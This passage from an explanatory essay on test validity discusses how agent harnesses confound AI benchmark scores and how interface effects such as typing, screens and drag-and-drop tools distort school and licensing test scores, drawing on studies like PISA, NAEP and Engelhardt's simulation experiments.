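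Zhang and colleagues consider only the buyer's interpretation well defined. Even that interpretation holds only if the buyer gets the harness the testers used. *Claw-Eval* (2026), an agent benchmark paper, points out that commercial harnesses change between releases, so nobody can reproduce a score after an update. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, concludes that a score can be interpreted only alongside the configuration that produced it, including the model version, the agent's permissions and the rules for retries and time limits.

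This position is milder than Chalhoub-Deville's. A model's parameters normally stay the same while it works on a task, and a researcher can run the same model in a different harness. The model and the harness can therefore be separated, although a single score reflects both.

### Conditions for a valid comparison

Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers can compare models, even if every score belongs to a model and harness together, provided they disclose the harness and use one of two designs. In a locked-harness design, every model runs in the same specified harness. In a factorial design, researchers vary both models and harnesses, using at least two of each, and keep the tasks, scoring and stopping rules constant.

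Two invented sets of scores show why both designs are useful:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Case 1:** model A | 60 | 50 |
| **Case 1:** model B | 50 | 40 |
| **Case 2:** model A | 60 | 50 |
| **Case 2:** model B | 50 | 60 |

In case 1, A scores ten points higher than B in either harness. But if one laboratory tests A in harness 2 and another tests B in harness 1, both report 50 and the models look equal. Locking the harness solves this problem. In case 2, A scores higher in harness 1 and B scores higher in harness 2. A locked harness would then produce a clear ranking that depended entirely on which harness the researchers had picked, and they could detect this only with the factorial design.

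Zhang and colleagues express the difference by dividing the variance of the scores into three parts:

total variance = model part + harness part + interaction

The model part is the variance of the models' average scores, and the harness part is the variance of the harnesses' average scores. The interaction is the remaining variance, which arises because some models gain more than others from a change of harness. In case 1 the total variance is 50 = 25 + 25 + 0, and in case 2 it is 25 = 0 + 0 + 25. A large harness part therefore doesn't affect a ranking as long as all the models use the same harness. The interaction can reverse a ranking but doesn't have to. If A scored 60 and 80 on harnesses 1 and 2 while B scored 50 and 55, A would gain much more from harness 2 but would lead on both. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask researchers to count the reversals as well.

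They also want every result to come with a "Harness Card" that lists details such as tools, memory, retry rules and permissions. They acknowledge that disclosure has limits, because a developer could still choose a harness that gives the result it wants. For example, it might try ten harnesses with its own model and only one with a rival's, then accurately describe the two it reports.

Benchmarks differ in whether they standardize the harness. *Claw-Eval* runs every model in the same harness, without model-specific adjustments, because a score from a commercial harness would partly reflect that product's engineering. *Harness-Bench* (2026) gives every configuration the same files and starting conditions but lets each keep its own prompts, tools and ways of recovering from errors. It scores only the final state of the work, including the files the agent produced. In one example, an agent that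 cleans up sales data correctly but gets the report wrong scores 0.79, as long as it has done nothing prohibited.

The common harness is better for comparing models, and the mixed configurations are better for comparing products, but a common harness may still favour some models. *Claw-Eval* responds to the suspicion that its harness favours Anthropic's Claude models by noting that no family of models led on every measure, and that the harness rejected fewer tool calls from some rival models than from Claude. These results make a strong bias towards Claude less likely, but they don't show how well each model would have done in a harness that suited it.

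Treating a score as a joint result of the model and the harness also doesn't justify a harness that does the whole task. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a case in which the harness made the decisive choices and seven models submitted byte-identical answers. The scoring checked only the form of the answers, so a set of invented records scored as high as the correct set. Such a score doesn't show which model is better, and a buyer couldn't rely on it either.

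### What counts as irrelevant for each claim

Some people object that separating the model from the harness is artificial because customers always use the two together. Zhang and colleagues agree for claims about a deployed agent, but insist on the separation for claims about models.

When a score is meant to show that an agent can do a job, whether the interface should count depends on the job. A firm that wants its invoices paid may not care whether an agent clicks through the accounting program or sends commands to it directly, in which case a test that required clicking would add an irrelevant demand. But if the program can be operated only through its screen, clicking is part of the job.

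| What the claim is about | Example | What counts as irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Model A repairs programs better than model B | Differences in prompts, tools, reply format, memory or retry rules, and any advantage from a harness that happens to suit one model |
| The deployed product | This coding agent, as customers receive it, repairs most bugs of a certain kind | Test conditions that customers won't meet, such as a substitute harness or a tighter limit on steps |
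| The job | This person or agent can keep the firm's accounts | Demands that the work doesn't make, such as skill with a screen that exists only in the test |

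## How an interface effect is told apart from a difference in skill

A tester who decides that skill with the controls is irrelevant to a claim still has to find out how much that skill affected the scores. She can measure how familiar test takers are with the controls and adjust for it, or compare groups that seem equally able. Both methods need only extra information about the test takers. If she can build new versions of the test, she can also change the task for a randomly chosen group, or have every test taker use more than one interface.

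### Adjusting for familiarity

The cheapest method is a questionnaire. Pupils report how often they use a computer, which serves as a measure of familiarity, and the tester uses regression to estimate how many points the score rises with each unit of it. The tester then lowers the scores of pupils with above-average familiarity and raises the scores of those below average, in proportion to their distance from the average.

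This goes wrong when the familiar pupils are also better at the subject. In the additive model, a score is the sum of the target skill T, an interface part I and random error. Suppose the interface part rises by c points for each unit of familiarity F, and the error is unrelated to F. The regression then gives

slope = c + Cov(T, F) / Var(F)

Only c comes from the interface. The other term is the extra skill that familiar pupils have on average, and the adjustment removes that too.

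In an invented physics class, each unit of familiarity adds 3 points to a pupil's score by making the controls easier to use. Pupils who are one unit more familiar also know 4 points' more physics on average, so a regression of score on familiarity has a slope of 7. Ana is one unit above average in familiarity and knows 60 points' worth of physics, so she scores 63. Ben is one unit below average and knows 54 points' worth, so he scores 51. Subtracting 3 points from Ana's score and adding 3 to Ben's would recover the true figures. Adjusting by the regression slope instead subtracts 7 from Ana's score and adds 7 to Ben's, giving 56 and 58. This wrongly puts Ben ahead, whereas the raw scores exaggerated the gap but had the two pupils in the right order.

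If the tester also has results from a paper test of the same physics, she can estimate the slope better by comparing pupils with equal paper results. A perfect paper test would bring the slope down to 3, but real tests contain error. If physics knowledge in this class has a standard deviation of 8 points, familiarity has a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the paper test has a reliability of 80 per cent, the slope is 4. Ana and Ben are then back in the right order, at 59 and 55, but four points apart instead of six.

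The outside measure may also share the interface. Engelhardt's 2017 dissertation, *Fertigkeiten für die Lösung von kognitiven ICT-Aufgaben*, reports how well three other tests predicted success on a simulation-based test of computer skills. Problem solving was the best predictor, with a coefficient of 0.32, against 0.17 for reading and 0.18 for computer knowledge. But only the problem-solving test required a computer, and Engelhardt and her colleagues suspect that this raised its coefficient. A tester who used such a test to measure pure ability would underestimate the interface effect, because pupils with equal scores on it would already be partly matched on their ability to control the interface.

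Measuring familiarity by questionnaire causes an error in the opposite direction. How often a pupil uses a computer is a poor guide to how well she can drag a slider, and such a noisy measure makes the slope too small. A single adjustment can therefore remove real skill while leaving some of the interface effect in place. There is also no good way to adjust for familiarity when the pupil learned some of the subject while gaining it. If Ana learned some of her physics by playing with simulations at home, her score should include that knowledge.

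### Comparing matched groups

To look for differential item functioning, an analyst might compare pupils who have a computer at home with pupils who don't. She sorts the pupils into bands by total score and, within each band, compares how often the two groups get a particular item right. Suppose that in one band, 70 per cent of the pupils with a computer get it right and 50 per cent of those without one do. The odds of success are 7 to 3 for the first group and 1 to 1 for the second, so the odds ratio is about 2.3. The widely used Mantel–Haenszel method combines the ratios from all the bands into a single figure. A figure near 1 means that, among pupils with similar total scores, the two groups did about equally well on the item.

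Matching allows for the possibility that one group has had less physics teaching. It works well for finding an item that differs from the rest, such as the only one in a test that requires dragging.

Matching pupils by score fails when every item uses the same interface. Suppose poor control of the interface makes pupils without a computer fail a quarter of the items they could otherwise solve. A girl in this group who could solve 16 items out of 20 scores 12, so the analyst matches her with pupils from the other group who can solve only 12. She and her matches all have a 60 per cent chance of solving the average item, so the analyst sees no difference between them, because the interface has already lowered the score used to match her.

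The results can be even more confusing when half the items share the interface. Suppose ten items require dragging, which lowers the success rate of pupils without a computer by 20 percentage points on each item, and the other ten require typing, which doesn't affect them. A pupil in this group with the skill to solve 70 per cent of the items scores 60 per cent overall, so the analyst matches her with pupils from the other group who have the skill to solve only 60 per cent. Compared with them, she is ten points behind on the dragging items and ten points ahead on the typing items. The analysis therefore shows half the true effect of dragging and a false advantage in typing. Analysts often drop suspect items from the matching score and repeat the comparison, but here they can't tell from the scores which ten to drop.

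To avoid this, the analyst needs a measure of skill from outside the test. If she matched pupils on a paper test, she would compare the girl who scored 12 with pupils who can solve 16, and see the loss. The paper test has to cover the same physics, be fair to both groups, and be reasonably accurate. If it is unreliable and one group really is better taught, pupils in that group will tend to know somewhat more than pupils in the other group with the same paper score, so an item can look biased when its interface is harmless.

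In one analysis, Engelhardt and her colleagues used a set of items from which their project had excluded those with differential item functioning. This screening was sensible, but it could not have removed a difficulty shared by all the items, which ran in the same simulation software. The method also compares groups, so it misses people who are clumsy with the software if they are spread evenly across both groups. A leaderboard of a few dozen AI models has too few test takers to fill the score bands.

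### Changing one part of the task

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the tester decides who gets which version. Engelhardt and her colleagues tested 983 pupils, aged 14 to 17, from 34 German schools. The pupils practised in the simulated environment, then worked with imitation browsers, email programs, spreadsheets and similar software. The researchers wanted to know whether the scores reflected the judgements people make when using computers or only their ability to perform basic operations.

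In one item, the pupil has an inbox with five emails and must forward the important ones to a new colleague, Caro. The third email is a hoax, but it looks trustworthy because it comes from a colleague. The pupil has to forward the fourth email and leave the first, third and fifth alone. A pupil who makes one wrong decision fails the item.

The researchers altered such items in two ways. Under the "change" approach, they made the judgement easier or harder but kept it in the task. For example, they replaced the colleague who sent the hoax with a mailing list, which should make pupils more suspicious. Under the "eliminate" approach, they removed the judgement by telling pupils which email to forward. Pupils still had to read the instruction, find the email and work the controls.

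Pupils were randomly assigned to test booklets. In the first hour, 773 worked on original items and 210 on changed ones. In the second hour, 220 of those who had done original items received items with the judgement eliminated. The final analysis covered 29 items made easier, 9 made harder and 18 with the judgement eliminated.

All the manipulations changed difficulty in the intended direction. For an item that an average pupil has an even chance of solving, the estimated effects would raise that chance to 63 per cent if the item were made easier and lower it to 29 per cent if it were made harder. Removing the judgement would raise it to 81 per cent.

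Difficulty alone doesn't show what an item measures, so the researchers also looked at how success was related to a test of technical knowledge and to pupils' reports of how often they used computers. If a changed item still measures the same skill, these relationships should stay the same. The researchers found no significant change for the easier items, but this is weak evidence that nothing changed. The coefficient for technical knowledge fell from 0.29 by an estimated 0.09, with a standard error of 0.07, so a fall of 0.2 would also fit the data. Success on the harder items was more closely related to technical knowledge than success on the originals, which the researchers thought reasonable because spotting a better disguised hoax takes more knowledge.

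The eliminate items' relationship to computer use went from slightly positive to slightly negative, which suggests that they measured something different. But their relationship to technical knowledge didn't change, although the researchers had expected it to. The researchers suggest that pupils may need such knowledge just to get around the software, for instance to find the forward button.

This matters for interface effects, even though the experiment changed the judgement and not the interface. An eliminate item tells pupils what to do, so it comes close to testing only the interface. By the study's estimates, an average pupil would still fail a typical eliminate item nearly a quarter of the time. Some of those failures may come from misreading or from tiredness in the second hour, so a quarter is only a rough guide to how often pupils failed because of the controls.

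Engelhardt and her colleagues propose a complementary experiment in which pupils see screenshots, so they still have to make the judgement but don't have to navigate. If technical knowledge mattered less with screenshots, some of its effect on the original items must have come from navigation. Removing only the navigation is difficult, though. If a screenshot shows the suspicious part of an email, the pupil no longer has to decide to look for it, and that decision may be part of the target skill.

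Random assignment lets the tester attribute the average difference in scores to the new version without measuring every way the pupils differ. She still can't tell which pupils the interface held back. If half of them would gain ten points from a new interface and the other half would lose ten, the average effect is zero, and she can't identify who belongs to each group because each pupil took only one version.

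### Putting every taker through every interface

In a crossed design, every test taker does the tasks through every interface being compared. The usual way to analyse the results is generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues (1972) set out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. It divides measurement error by source, whereas classical test theory, which they thought "just a little too tidy" for real data, has a single error term. *Educational Measurement* treats generalizability theory as one of the three main approaches to reliability, alongside classical test theory and item response theory.

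An investigator first estimates the variance components, which are the amounts of variance due to takers, interfaces, tasks and the combinations of these. She then uses them to predict how dependable the scores would be with a different number of tasks or interfaces. For a test in which everyone does the same tasks through the same interfaces, the formula for how dependably it ranks takers is

D = V(taker) / [V(taker) + V(taker × interface)/nᵢ + V(taker × task)/nₜ + V(rest)/(nᵢ × nₜ)]

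Here nᵢ is the number of interfaces and nₜ is the number of tasks. V(taker) is the variance, across takers, of the average score each would get over all interfaces and tasks of the kind sampled. V(taker × interface) is the variance due to an interaction like the one between models and harnesses, V(taker × task) is the equivalent for tasks, and V(rest) is the remaining variance. Psychometricians call D the generalizability coefficient, and it ranges from 0 to 1.

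*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to AI models, with harnesses in place of interfaces. The formula leaves out the variance of the interfaces themselves, because an interface that lowers every score by the same amount does not change the ranking. That loss does count as error when the tester compares scores with a pass mark. In an example from NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), the taker variance is 0.25. The error variance that can alter the ranking is 0.09, which gives a coefficient of 0.74. The error variance that can alter the scores themselves is 0.12, which lowers the coefficient to 0.68.

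Suppose V(taker) is 60, V(taker × interface) is 20, V(taker × task) is 40 and V(rest) is 80. With one interface and 20 tasks, D is 60/86, or 0.70. Using 200 tasks would raise D only to 0.74, and adding more could never raise it above 0.75, because the taker × interface term doesn't shrink. Using the same ten tasks on each of two interfaces would raise D to 0.77 with the same number of attempts as the original test.

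A small invented example shows how to calculate the interaction from a table of scores:

| | Interface 1 | Interface 2 | Model mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| **Model B** | 50 | 55 | 52.5 |
| **Interface mean** | 55 | 47.5 | 51.25 |

The overall mean is 51.25. Each model's mean is 1.25 points away from it, and each interface's mean is 3.75 points away. To find the interaction in a cell, subtract the model mean and the interface mean from the score and add the overall mean back. For model A in interface 1, that is

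60 − 50 − 55 + 51.25 = 6.25

The interaction is also +6.25 for B in interface 2, and it is −6.25 for A in interface 2 and B in interface 1. It is larger than either main effect. B is 2.5 points ahead on average, but A leads by 10 in interface 1 and trails by 15 in interface 2. The ranking reverses between interfaces because the interaction is larger than the model effect of 1.25.

B's better average is therefore poor evidence that it would also do better in a third interface. The variance between the two model means is 3.1, with the usual small-sample correction. An interaction of this size, averaged over two interfaces, would be expected to produce a variance of about 78 by itself, so the best estimates of V(taker) and D are both zero. Two models and two interfaces are far too few for an accurate estimate, but this table does not justify calling either model better.

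A variance component includes the effects of everything that differs between the conditions, which may be more than the interface. *The psychometric structure of a game-based assessment* (Close, 2022) analysed a game that employers used to select staff, with data from three groups of candidates. Each level of the game was a separate activity, and several levels fed into the score for each trait. The largest component, 14 to 15 per cent of the variance, was the combination of candidate, trait and level. Differences between candidates on a trait that were consistent across levels accounted for about 4 per cent at most. So a candidate's score for a trait depended heavily on which level produced it. But the levels differed in both the situations they presented and what candidates had to do, and these components can't separate the two. To isolate the effect of the controls, an investigator would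 have to build two versions of the same level that differed only in their controls.

### Why one run of each combination isn't enough

The table has one score per cell, and AI models often give different answers to the same task on different runs, so the 6.25 could be chance. Suppose the tester repeats all four combinations. If A scores 59 and 41 in the two interfaces and B scores 51 and 54, the reversal has appeared again. If A scores 48 and 52 and B scores 53 and 49, the ranking has reversed in the opposite direction, and the first result was probably chance.

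A convenient measure is how much more A loses than B on moving from interface 1 to interface 2. In the original table A loses 20 points and B gains 5, so the figure is 25. If single runs of a combination vary independently with a standard deviation of s points, the standard error of this figure after r runs of each combination is

2s / √r

When s is 10, one run gives a standard error of 20, so a difference of 25 is weak evidence. Sixteen runs reduce the standard error to 5.

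Testers also need to repeat each task with the same model and harness. In the leaderboard data that Hardy and colleagues analysed, the same model had seldom tried the same task twice in the same harness, so they couldn't tell whether a model suited a harness on a particular task or had just been lucky. Testers need new tasks too, because repeating the same ones doesn't show that the pattern would hold for others.

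People are harder to test repeatedly because they remember. A pupil who does an experiment in a simulation may do better with real equipment afterwards. The tester can have half the pupils start with the simulation and half with the equipment, which keeps the practice effect from favouring one interface, but the effect still adds noise to the scores. An AI model whose harness stores nothing between runs doesn't have this problem.

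Research on school science shows how much testing pupils a second time can change the conclusion. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter concluded in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* that different methods of testing the same skills "do not converge". An analysis published in 1993 had likewise found that an observer's marks and pupils' notebooks were interchangeable, but that computer simulations could not replace either. That looks like an interface effect, but pupils normally did each task only once, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a pupil was consistently worse at one task or had done it badly that day.

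Shavelson, Ruiz-Primo and Wiley (1999), in *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, re-examined the data and withdrew the conclusion about simulations, finding that observation, notebooks and simulations were equally interchangeable. All three were limited by how much pupils' performance varied between tasks and between occasions.

Webb and colleagues (2000), in *The dependability and interchangeability of assessment methods in science*, gave eighth-graders two versions of a test on electric circuits, one with real equipment and one on paper, and repeated both about a month later. Counting the occasion as a source of error lowered the estimated dependability of the scores. It also changed how the researchers interpreted the correlation between the two versions, since some of the disagreement came from pupils performing differently on the two occasions.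 But it made little difference to their estimate of what the correlation would be without measurement error.

To tell an interface effect from a difference in skill, researchers can compare two attempts through the same interface with two attempts through different ones. If hands-on and simulated tests measure different things, a pupil's two hands-on scores should agree better with each other than with her simulation scores. Rosenquist, Shavelson and Ruiz-Primo (2000), in *On the “Exchangeability” of Hands-On and Computer-Simulated Science Performance Assessments*, report that the correlations for a set of circuit puzzles did not fit this pattern. They also rejected the idea that pupils lacked experience with computers, because their classes had computers and used them for simulations, among other things, but this is fairly weak evidence about any individual pupil. They had better evidence,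 from randomised experiments and recordings of pupils thinking aloud, that the on-screen icons were not to blame.

Two explanations remained. Pupils who half understand circuits may perform erratically on any test, or their partial understanding may show up differently with real wires than on a screen. To decide between these explanations, the researchers wanted to test experts, whose knowledge should be complete, so they recruited high-school physics students. But these students were no more expert than the elementary-school pupils, so the study could not settle the question.

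## What unfamiliar keyboards, on-screen tools and simulations cost test takers

Pupils who click an answer on a screen do almost as well as pupils who tick it on paper. In 1993 Mead and Drasgow combined 29 studies of ability tests and found that the computer versions were harder by only 0.04 of a standard deviation, although the medium mattered much more when takers had to work quickly. Russell and Haney (1997), in *Testing Writing on Computers*, cite this result but point out that such comparisons had mostly used multiple-choice tests. A pupil who has to write a paragraph, drag labels or draw a line spends more of the test working the controls, so unfamiliar controls can lower her score more.

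### Writing by hand and by keyboard

Russell and Haney's experiment followed an unexpected drop in writing results at a school in Worcester, Massachusetts. Teachers had made writing a priority that year, but the share of pupils who wrote a satisfactory passage about a superhero fell from 71 to 41 per cent, and results on three other writing tasks also fell. Every classroom had computers, and pupils were increasingly writing on them but still took the tests by hand. One teacher suggested that this mismatch had lowered the results.

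To find out, the researchers chose pupils at random from grades six to eight to take a writing test on computer or on paper. The pupils discussed a picture of a mural in small groups and then wrote about it alone. The computer had no spell-checker. Typists copied out the handwritten passages, mistakes included, so that the three markers couldn't tell which pupils had used a pencil.

Of the 40 pupils who wrote on computer, 27 produced an adequate passage, compared with 14 of the 46 who wrote by hand. The computer group's average score was 0.94 of a standard deviation higher, which puts its average pupil ahead of about 83 per cent of those who wrote by hand. The difference was larger for short written answers, at 0.99 in language arts and 1.25 in science. Scores on the multiple-choice questions did not differ significantly.

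Pupils at the keyboard wrote an average of about 205 words, compared with about 112 for the others. Longer passages tended to get higher marks, but length accounted for less than half of the variance in scores. Novelty may also have helped. After using the computer, one pupil said, "I thought we were going to be taking a test." Russell and Haney doubt that enthusiasm explains much, because it should have raised the multiple-choice scores too, and because experiments that paid pupils or raised the stakes had produced effect sizes of at most 0.24.

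The experiment used one long writing task at one unusual school, and the markers agreed only moderately. The computer group also did slightly better on a test that everyone took on paper. Allowing for that reduces the gap in writing from 0.51 to 0.44 points on a four-point scale, which is still large. The unfamiliar interface for these Worcester pupils was therefore probably pencil and paper, but Russell and Haney had no record of how much each pupil used a computer, so they couldn't show which pupils it disadvantaged most.

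Russell (1999), in *Testing On Computers*, filled that gap by testing 229 eighth-graders whose computer experience varied much more. They typed an average of 16.5 words a minute, at a time when most employers wanted at least 40 from a secretary. Each pupil took one subject on computer and another on paper, and Russell chose which at random.

On one language arts test, the paper group averaged 5.84 points and the computer group 5.83, but the effect of using a computer varied with typing speed. Pupils who typed at least half a standard deviation faster than average did moderately better on computer, while those who typed half a standard deviation slower did substantially worse. Half a standard deviation was less than three words a minute, so the faster pupils typed about 19 words a minute and the slower ones about 14.

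Taking the test on a computer raised science scores by about 1.5 points, after Russell adjusted for earlier test results, and lowered maths scores by about as much. Each effect is a little over a third of a standard deviation. Russell reports just under 0.2, but that is a standardised regression coefficient, which for two groups of equal size is half the gap between them in standard deviations. Faster typists lost less in maths. Russell told Education Week (1999) that the computer "didn't allow [students] to show their work the way they're used to". That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Russell left out questions that required a drawing or a graph, and including them might well have made the loss greater.

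### Keyboard skill in a national sample

The American national assessment tried out an online writing test in 2002. *Does it Matter if I Take My Writing Test on Computer?* (Horkay, Bennett and colleagues, 2006) compared 1,255 eighth-graders who wrote two essays on computer with 2,878 who had written the same essays by hand a few months earlier. Both samples were roughly representative of the country, and their average scores did not differ significantly.

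Taking the test on computer did not measurably disadvantage most of the groups that the assessment reports on, either. Horkay and colleagues compared pupils by gender, ethnicity, parental education and type of school, and found only one significant difference: pupils from suburbs and large towns scored 0.15 of a standard deviation lower on computer. But some of the groups were small, so the study could have missed real differences.

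For individual pupils, though, computer familiarity helped predict online scores. Before the online essays, pupils copied a passage for two minutes and did five editing exercises, such as moving a sentence. For 660 of them, the researchers also had results from an earlier paper test with different essays. Paper scores alone accounted for 36 per cent of the variance in these pupils' online scores. Adding the measures of computer familiarity raised this to 47 per cent.

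Horkay and colleagues' model predicts a gap in online scores between two pupils who write equally well on paper but differ in computer familiarity. If one is a standard deviation below average on every measure of familiarity and the other a standard deviation above, the predicted gap is 0.9 points on a six-point scale, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Pupils' performance on practical computer exercises, above all their typing speed, accounted for nearly all of this gap. Once the model accounted for typing and editing skill, pupils' answers to questions about how much they used computers no longer made a significant difference. A tester who had only the questionnaire might have concluded that familiarity hardly mattered.

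Good typists might also be better writers in ways that a single paper test misses. Horkay and colleagues checked this by reversing the prediction, using online scores to predict paper scores. If keyboard skill stood in for writing talent, it should have improved this prediction too, but it added less than 2 percentage points. This supports their interpretation but doesn't prove it. Among pupils with equal online scores, good typists owe part of their score to the keyboard and should do worse on paper, which could hide some extra writing talent.

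Slow typists' lower scores aren't an error if the test is meant to measure writing on a computer. Horkay and colleagues suggest that pupils with good computer skills may actually write better on a computer because it is a useful tool for them. If the test is meant to measure writing in general, using only paper or only computers probably underestimates the country's pupils, since some would have done better in the other medium.

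The type of computer can also affect scores. Many schools lacked suitable equipment, so about 65 per cent of pupils used laptops brought by the testing staff, which had smaller screens and keyboards than most school computers. Girls who used these laptops scored 0.39 of a standard deviation lower than girls who used their school's computers, even after the researchers adjusted for paper writing scores. The laptops had not been assigned to schools at random, so the researchers also ran a small randomised experiment, with usable results from 76 pupils. Pupils did better on the school desktops in one essay but not in the other, and the difference between girls and boys did not reappear. The researchers noted in 2006 that laptops had improved since the study, so the size of the effect is out of date.

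### The same questions on paper and on screen

PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, moved to computers in most countries in 2015. A field trial the year before had randomly assigned pupils within each school to answer old PISA questions on paper or on screen. *PISA 2015* (Jerrim, Micklewright and colleagues, 2018) analysed the results for about 3,400 pupils in Germany, Ireland and Sweden.

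Pupils who used a computer scored lower than those who used paper in all three subjects in Germany, Ireland and Sweden. The gap was 0.10 to 0.20 of a standard deviation in maths, 0.15 to 0.20 in reading, and from 0.07 (Sweden) to 0.25 (Germany) in science. A gap of 0.2 is about 20 PISA points, which is more than average science scores fell in either Germany or Ireland between 2012 and 2015. A country that switched to computers could therefore appear to have got worse at science even if its pupils knew just as much as before.

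Between two-thirds and four-fifths of the questions were harder on screen, mostly by a small amount, so the gap was not caused by a few badly converted questions. Only 20 of the 240 questions showed a difference of more than ten percentage points, and the hardest questions on paper were generally also the hardest on screen. Scores fell about equally for strong and weak pupils, and for boys and girls with two exceptions. In Irish reading, girls' scores fell by 0.31 of a standard deviation and boys' hardly changed. In Swedish science, boys' scores fell by 0.23 and girls' did not fall. With nine such comparisons, one of these exceptions could easily be due to chance.

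The Educational Testing Service (ETS), the contractor that calculated the scores, had to make the 2015 results comparable with earlier ones. It used a model in which

log-odds of a correct answer = αᵢθ + βᵢ − δᵢ

Here θ is the pupil's ability, βᵢ is how easy question i is on paper, αᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong pupils from weak ones, and δᵢ is the extra difficulty on screen. ETS considered using one δ for every question, but this fitted the data poorly. It also tried replacing δᵢ with a term that depended on each pupil's own skill at computer tests. That version fitted slightly better, but its scores correlated above 0.99 with those from the model with δᵢ, so ETS kept that simpler model. This is reasonable for national averages, but it means that two pupils who gave the same answers got the same correction, even if only one of them had struggled with the computer.

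ETS linked the new scores to the old using the 61 science, 51 maths and 65 reading questions for which it judged δᵢ to be zero. Jerrim and colleagues repeated their comparison using only these questions. The gap shrank to around 0.1 in reading and maths, and most of the remaining differences were not statistically significant, but the gap for science in Germany was still about 0.2. The correction seems to have reduced the effect without fully removing it in every country.

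The OECD disputes how much anyone can conclude about particular countries from the field trial, which an official told Tes was not designed for that purpose (*More doubts cast on reliability of Pisa scores*). The OECD's *The PISA 2015 Field Trial Mode-Effect Study* lists comparing paper and screen as one of several aims. The OECD also concluded that the main effect of the medium was statistically significant in very few samples.

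That is limited reassurance, because the samples were small. In Germany, about 345 pupils answered the questions in any one subject on paper and about 480 on screen. By a rough calculation, the standard error of the difference is 0.07 standard deviations, so a real loss of 0.1 standard deviations would usually not be statistically significant. The OECD's point about generalising is stronger, because countries did not have to choose the schools at random. The experiment is good evidence that the screen lowered scores in the schools that took part, but weaker evidence about whole countries.

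It also can't show why the pupils lost marks. Jerrim and colleagues mention possible causes such as reading from a screen, computer skills, different test-taking strategies, technical problems and lower engagement. Robitzsch and colleagues (2017) re-analysed the German results and suggested that some pupils were unfamiliar with using computers in class.

### Dragging, ordering and drawing

The PISA trial used questions originally written for paper. Technology-enhanced items are questions that have pupils do things they can't do on paper, such as drag pictures into place or click on part of a scene. Their designers hope to measure more of the target skill and reduce lucky guesses.

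The best way to measure how the extra controls affect pupils is to ask the same question with and without them. *Performance of Technology-Enhanced Items in Grades 1–12 English Language Proficiency Assessments* (Kim, Tywoniw and Chapman, 2020) compared 1.2 million pupils' scores on pairs of questions from an American reading test for English learners. The questions in each pair had the same content and scoring but differed in how pupils responded. The interactive versions were slightly harder and generally took longer.

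Although the interactive questions took longer, on average they separated stronger readers from weaker ones no better than the multiple-choice questions did. They tended to provide more information about pupils in higher grades or with better English, but they provided more information per minute, on average, only in grades six to eight. A test with a fixed time limit would generally have room for fewer of them, so in the other grades the designer would need another reason to include them, such as a closer resemblance to real reading.

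Interactive questions can be slightly harder than multiple-choice ones because they are harder to guess, even if pupils have no trouble with the mouse. Suppose a pupil knows the answers to 60 per cent of the questions. With four options, she guesses a quarter of the rest correctly and scores 70 per cent. If a dragging version has twelve possible arrangements, luck adds only about 3 points, and she scores 63 per cent although she handles the controls perfectly. Where an interactive version allows more wrong answers than the multiple-choice version, part of the added difficulty may be an improvement in the test. Pupils also used on-screen aids such as the highlighter more often on the interactive questions, which could indicate either trouble or closer reading.

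Results from mathematics are more favourable to the new formats. TIMSS, an international study of mathematics and science, offered countries a computer version in 2019. It included ordinary questions, some converted to use dragging or on-screen drawing, and longer interactive problems about a building, some robots and the speed of a dinosaur. In a 2024 report for the IEA, which runs TIMSS, Wools, Drijvers and colleagues compared the questions that needed such tools with those that didn't (*Validity evidence and measurement properties in technology-enhanced items*).

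Among the ordinary questions for eighth-graders, those with on-screen tools were not systematically harder or slower to answer. In the longer problems, questions with these tools were among the easier ones. But the researchers compared the difficulty of only about a dozen such questions from the ordinary booklets, and none had a counterpart that tested the same content without the tool. A question that requires dragging may be easy because its mathematics is easy, and even more pupils might have got it right if they had answered by ticking a box.

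Two questions in the longer problems took pupils the most time. In one they had to draw the outlines of three parts of a building, and in the other they had to work out a robot's rule by filling in numbers. Wools and colleagues suggest that the number of separate actions explains this, since most other questions with on-screen tools took about as long as those without. If so, a single drag adds little time, and designers should worry more about questions that need a long series of movements.

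Extra time is a poor measure of trouble with the controls, though, because a slow pupil may be struggling with the drawing tool or just taking care. Malaysian pupils took longer over the building drawing than their general pace predicted and did better than their overall results predicted, compared with pupils in Hong Kong. The extra time accounted for the better results. Turkish pupils also took longer than predicted but did worse than predicted, compared with Swedish pupils.

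### What a tutorial can and cannot fix

Testers usually try to remove these losses by teaching pupils the controls first. Horkay and colleagues gave every pupil in the online group a tutorial on using the mouse, scrolling, moving between questions and using the word processor, with two minutes to practise. Keyboard skill still made a large difference. Because everyone took the tutorial, nobody knows how much worse the slow typists would have done without it. The result makes sense, though, because two minutes is long enough to learn where the "undo" button is but not to learn to type.

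In the same study, some pupils had taken the main paper writing test a few weeks earlier, while others had taken a reading test. The two groups' online essay scores did not differ significantly, so one earlier writing test probably gave pupils no large advantage. However, the difference was fairly close to significant, and the earlier test gave practice in writing essays rather than in using the software.

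The 983 pupils in the German experiment also practiced in the simulated programs before the test, but a fair number still failed items that told them exactly what to do. Simulations demand more than typing, because test takers have to discover which actions are possible and how to request them. In the simulated cases of the American medical licensing examination, a doctor who doesn't know how to order a blood test in the software may appear not to have thought of ordering one.

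Practice with such a simulation teaches both how to work the software and how to manage a case. If doctors who practise more also score higher, unfamiliarity with the software may have lowered the others' scores, the practice cases may have taught some medicine, or the more diligent doctors may have practised more. A tester could separate these explanations by randomly assigning some examinees to practise in the software on cases medically unrelated to the test, and others to read the same cases on paper. If the software group did better on the real test, familiarity with the controls would be the likely reason.

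### Have the losses shrunk?

Computers were already common when some of these losses appeared. In Horkay and colleagues' 2002 sample, 91 per cent of eighth-graders used a computer at home, yet 7 per cent said they did not write on one at all and another 22 per cent did so only a little. In 2014, pupils in the PISA field trial still did worse on screen. Scores fell again when the American national assessment moved its maths and reading tests to digital devices in 2017, especially among fourth-graders. These results show that general familiarity with computers had not eliminated the losses, though they don't form a trend because the studies tested different subjects and ages.

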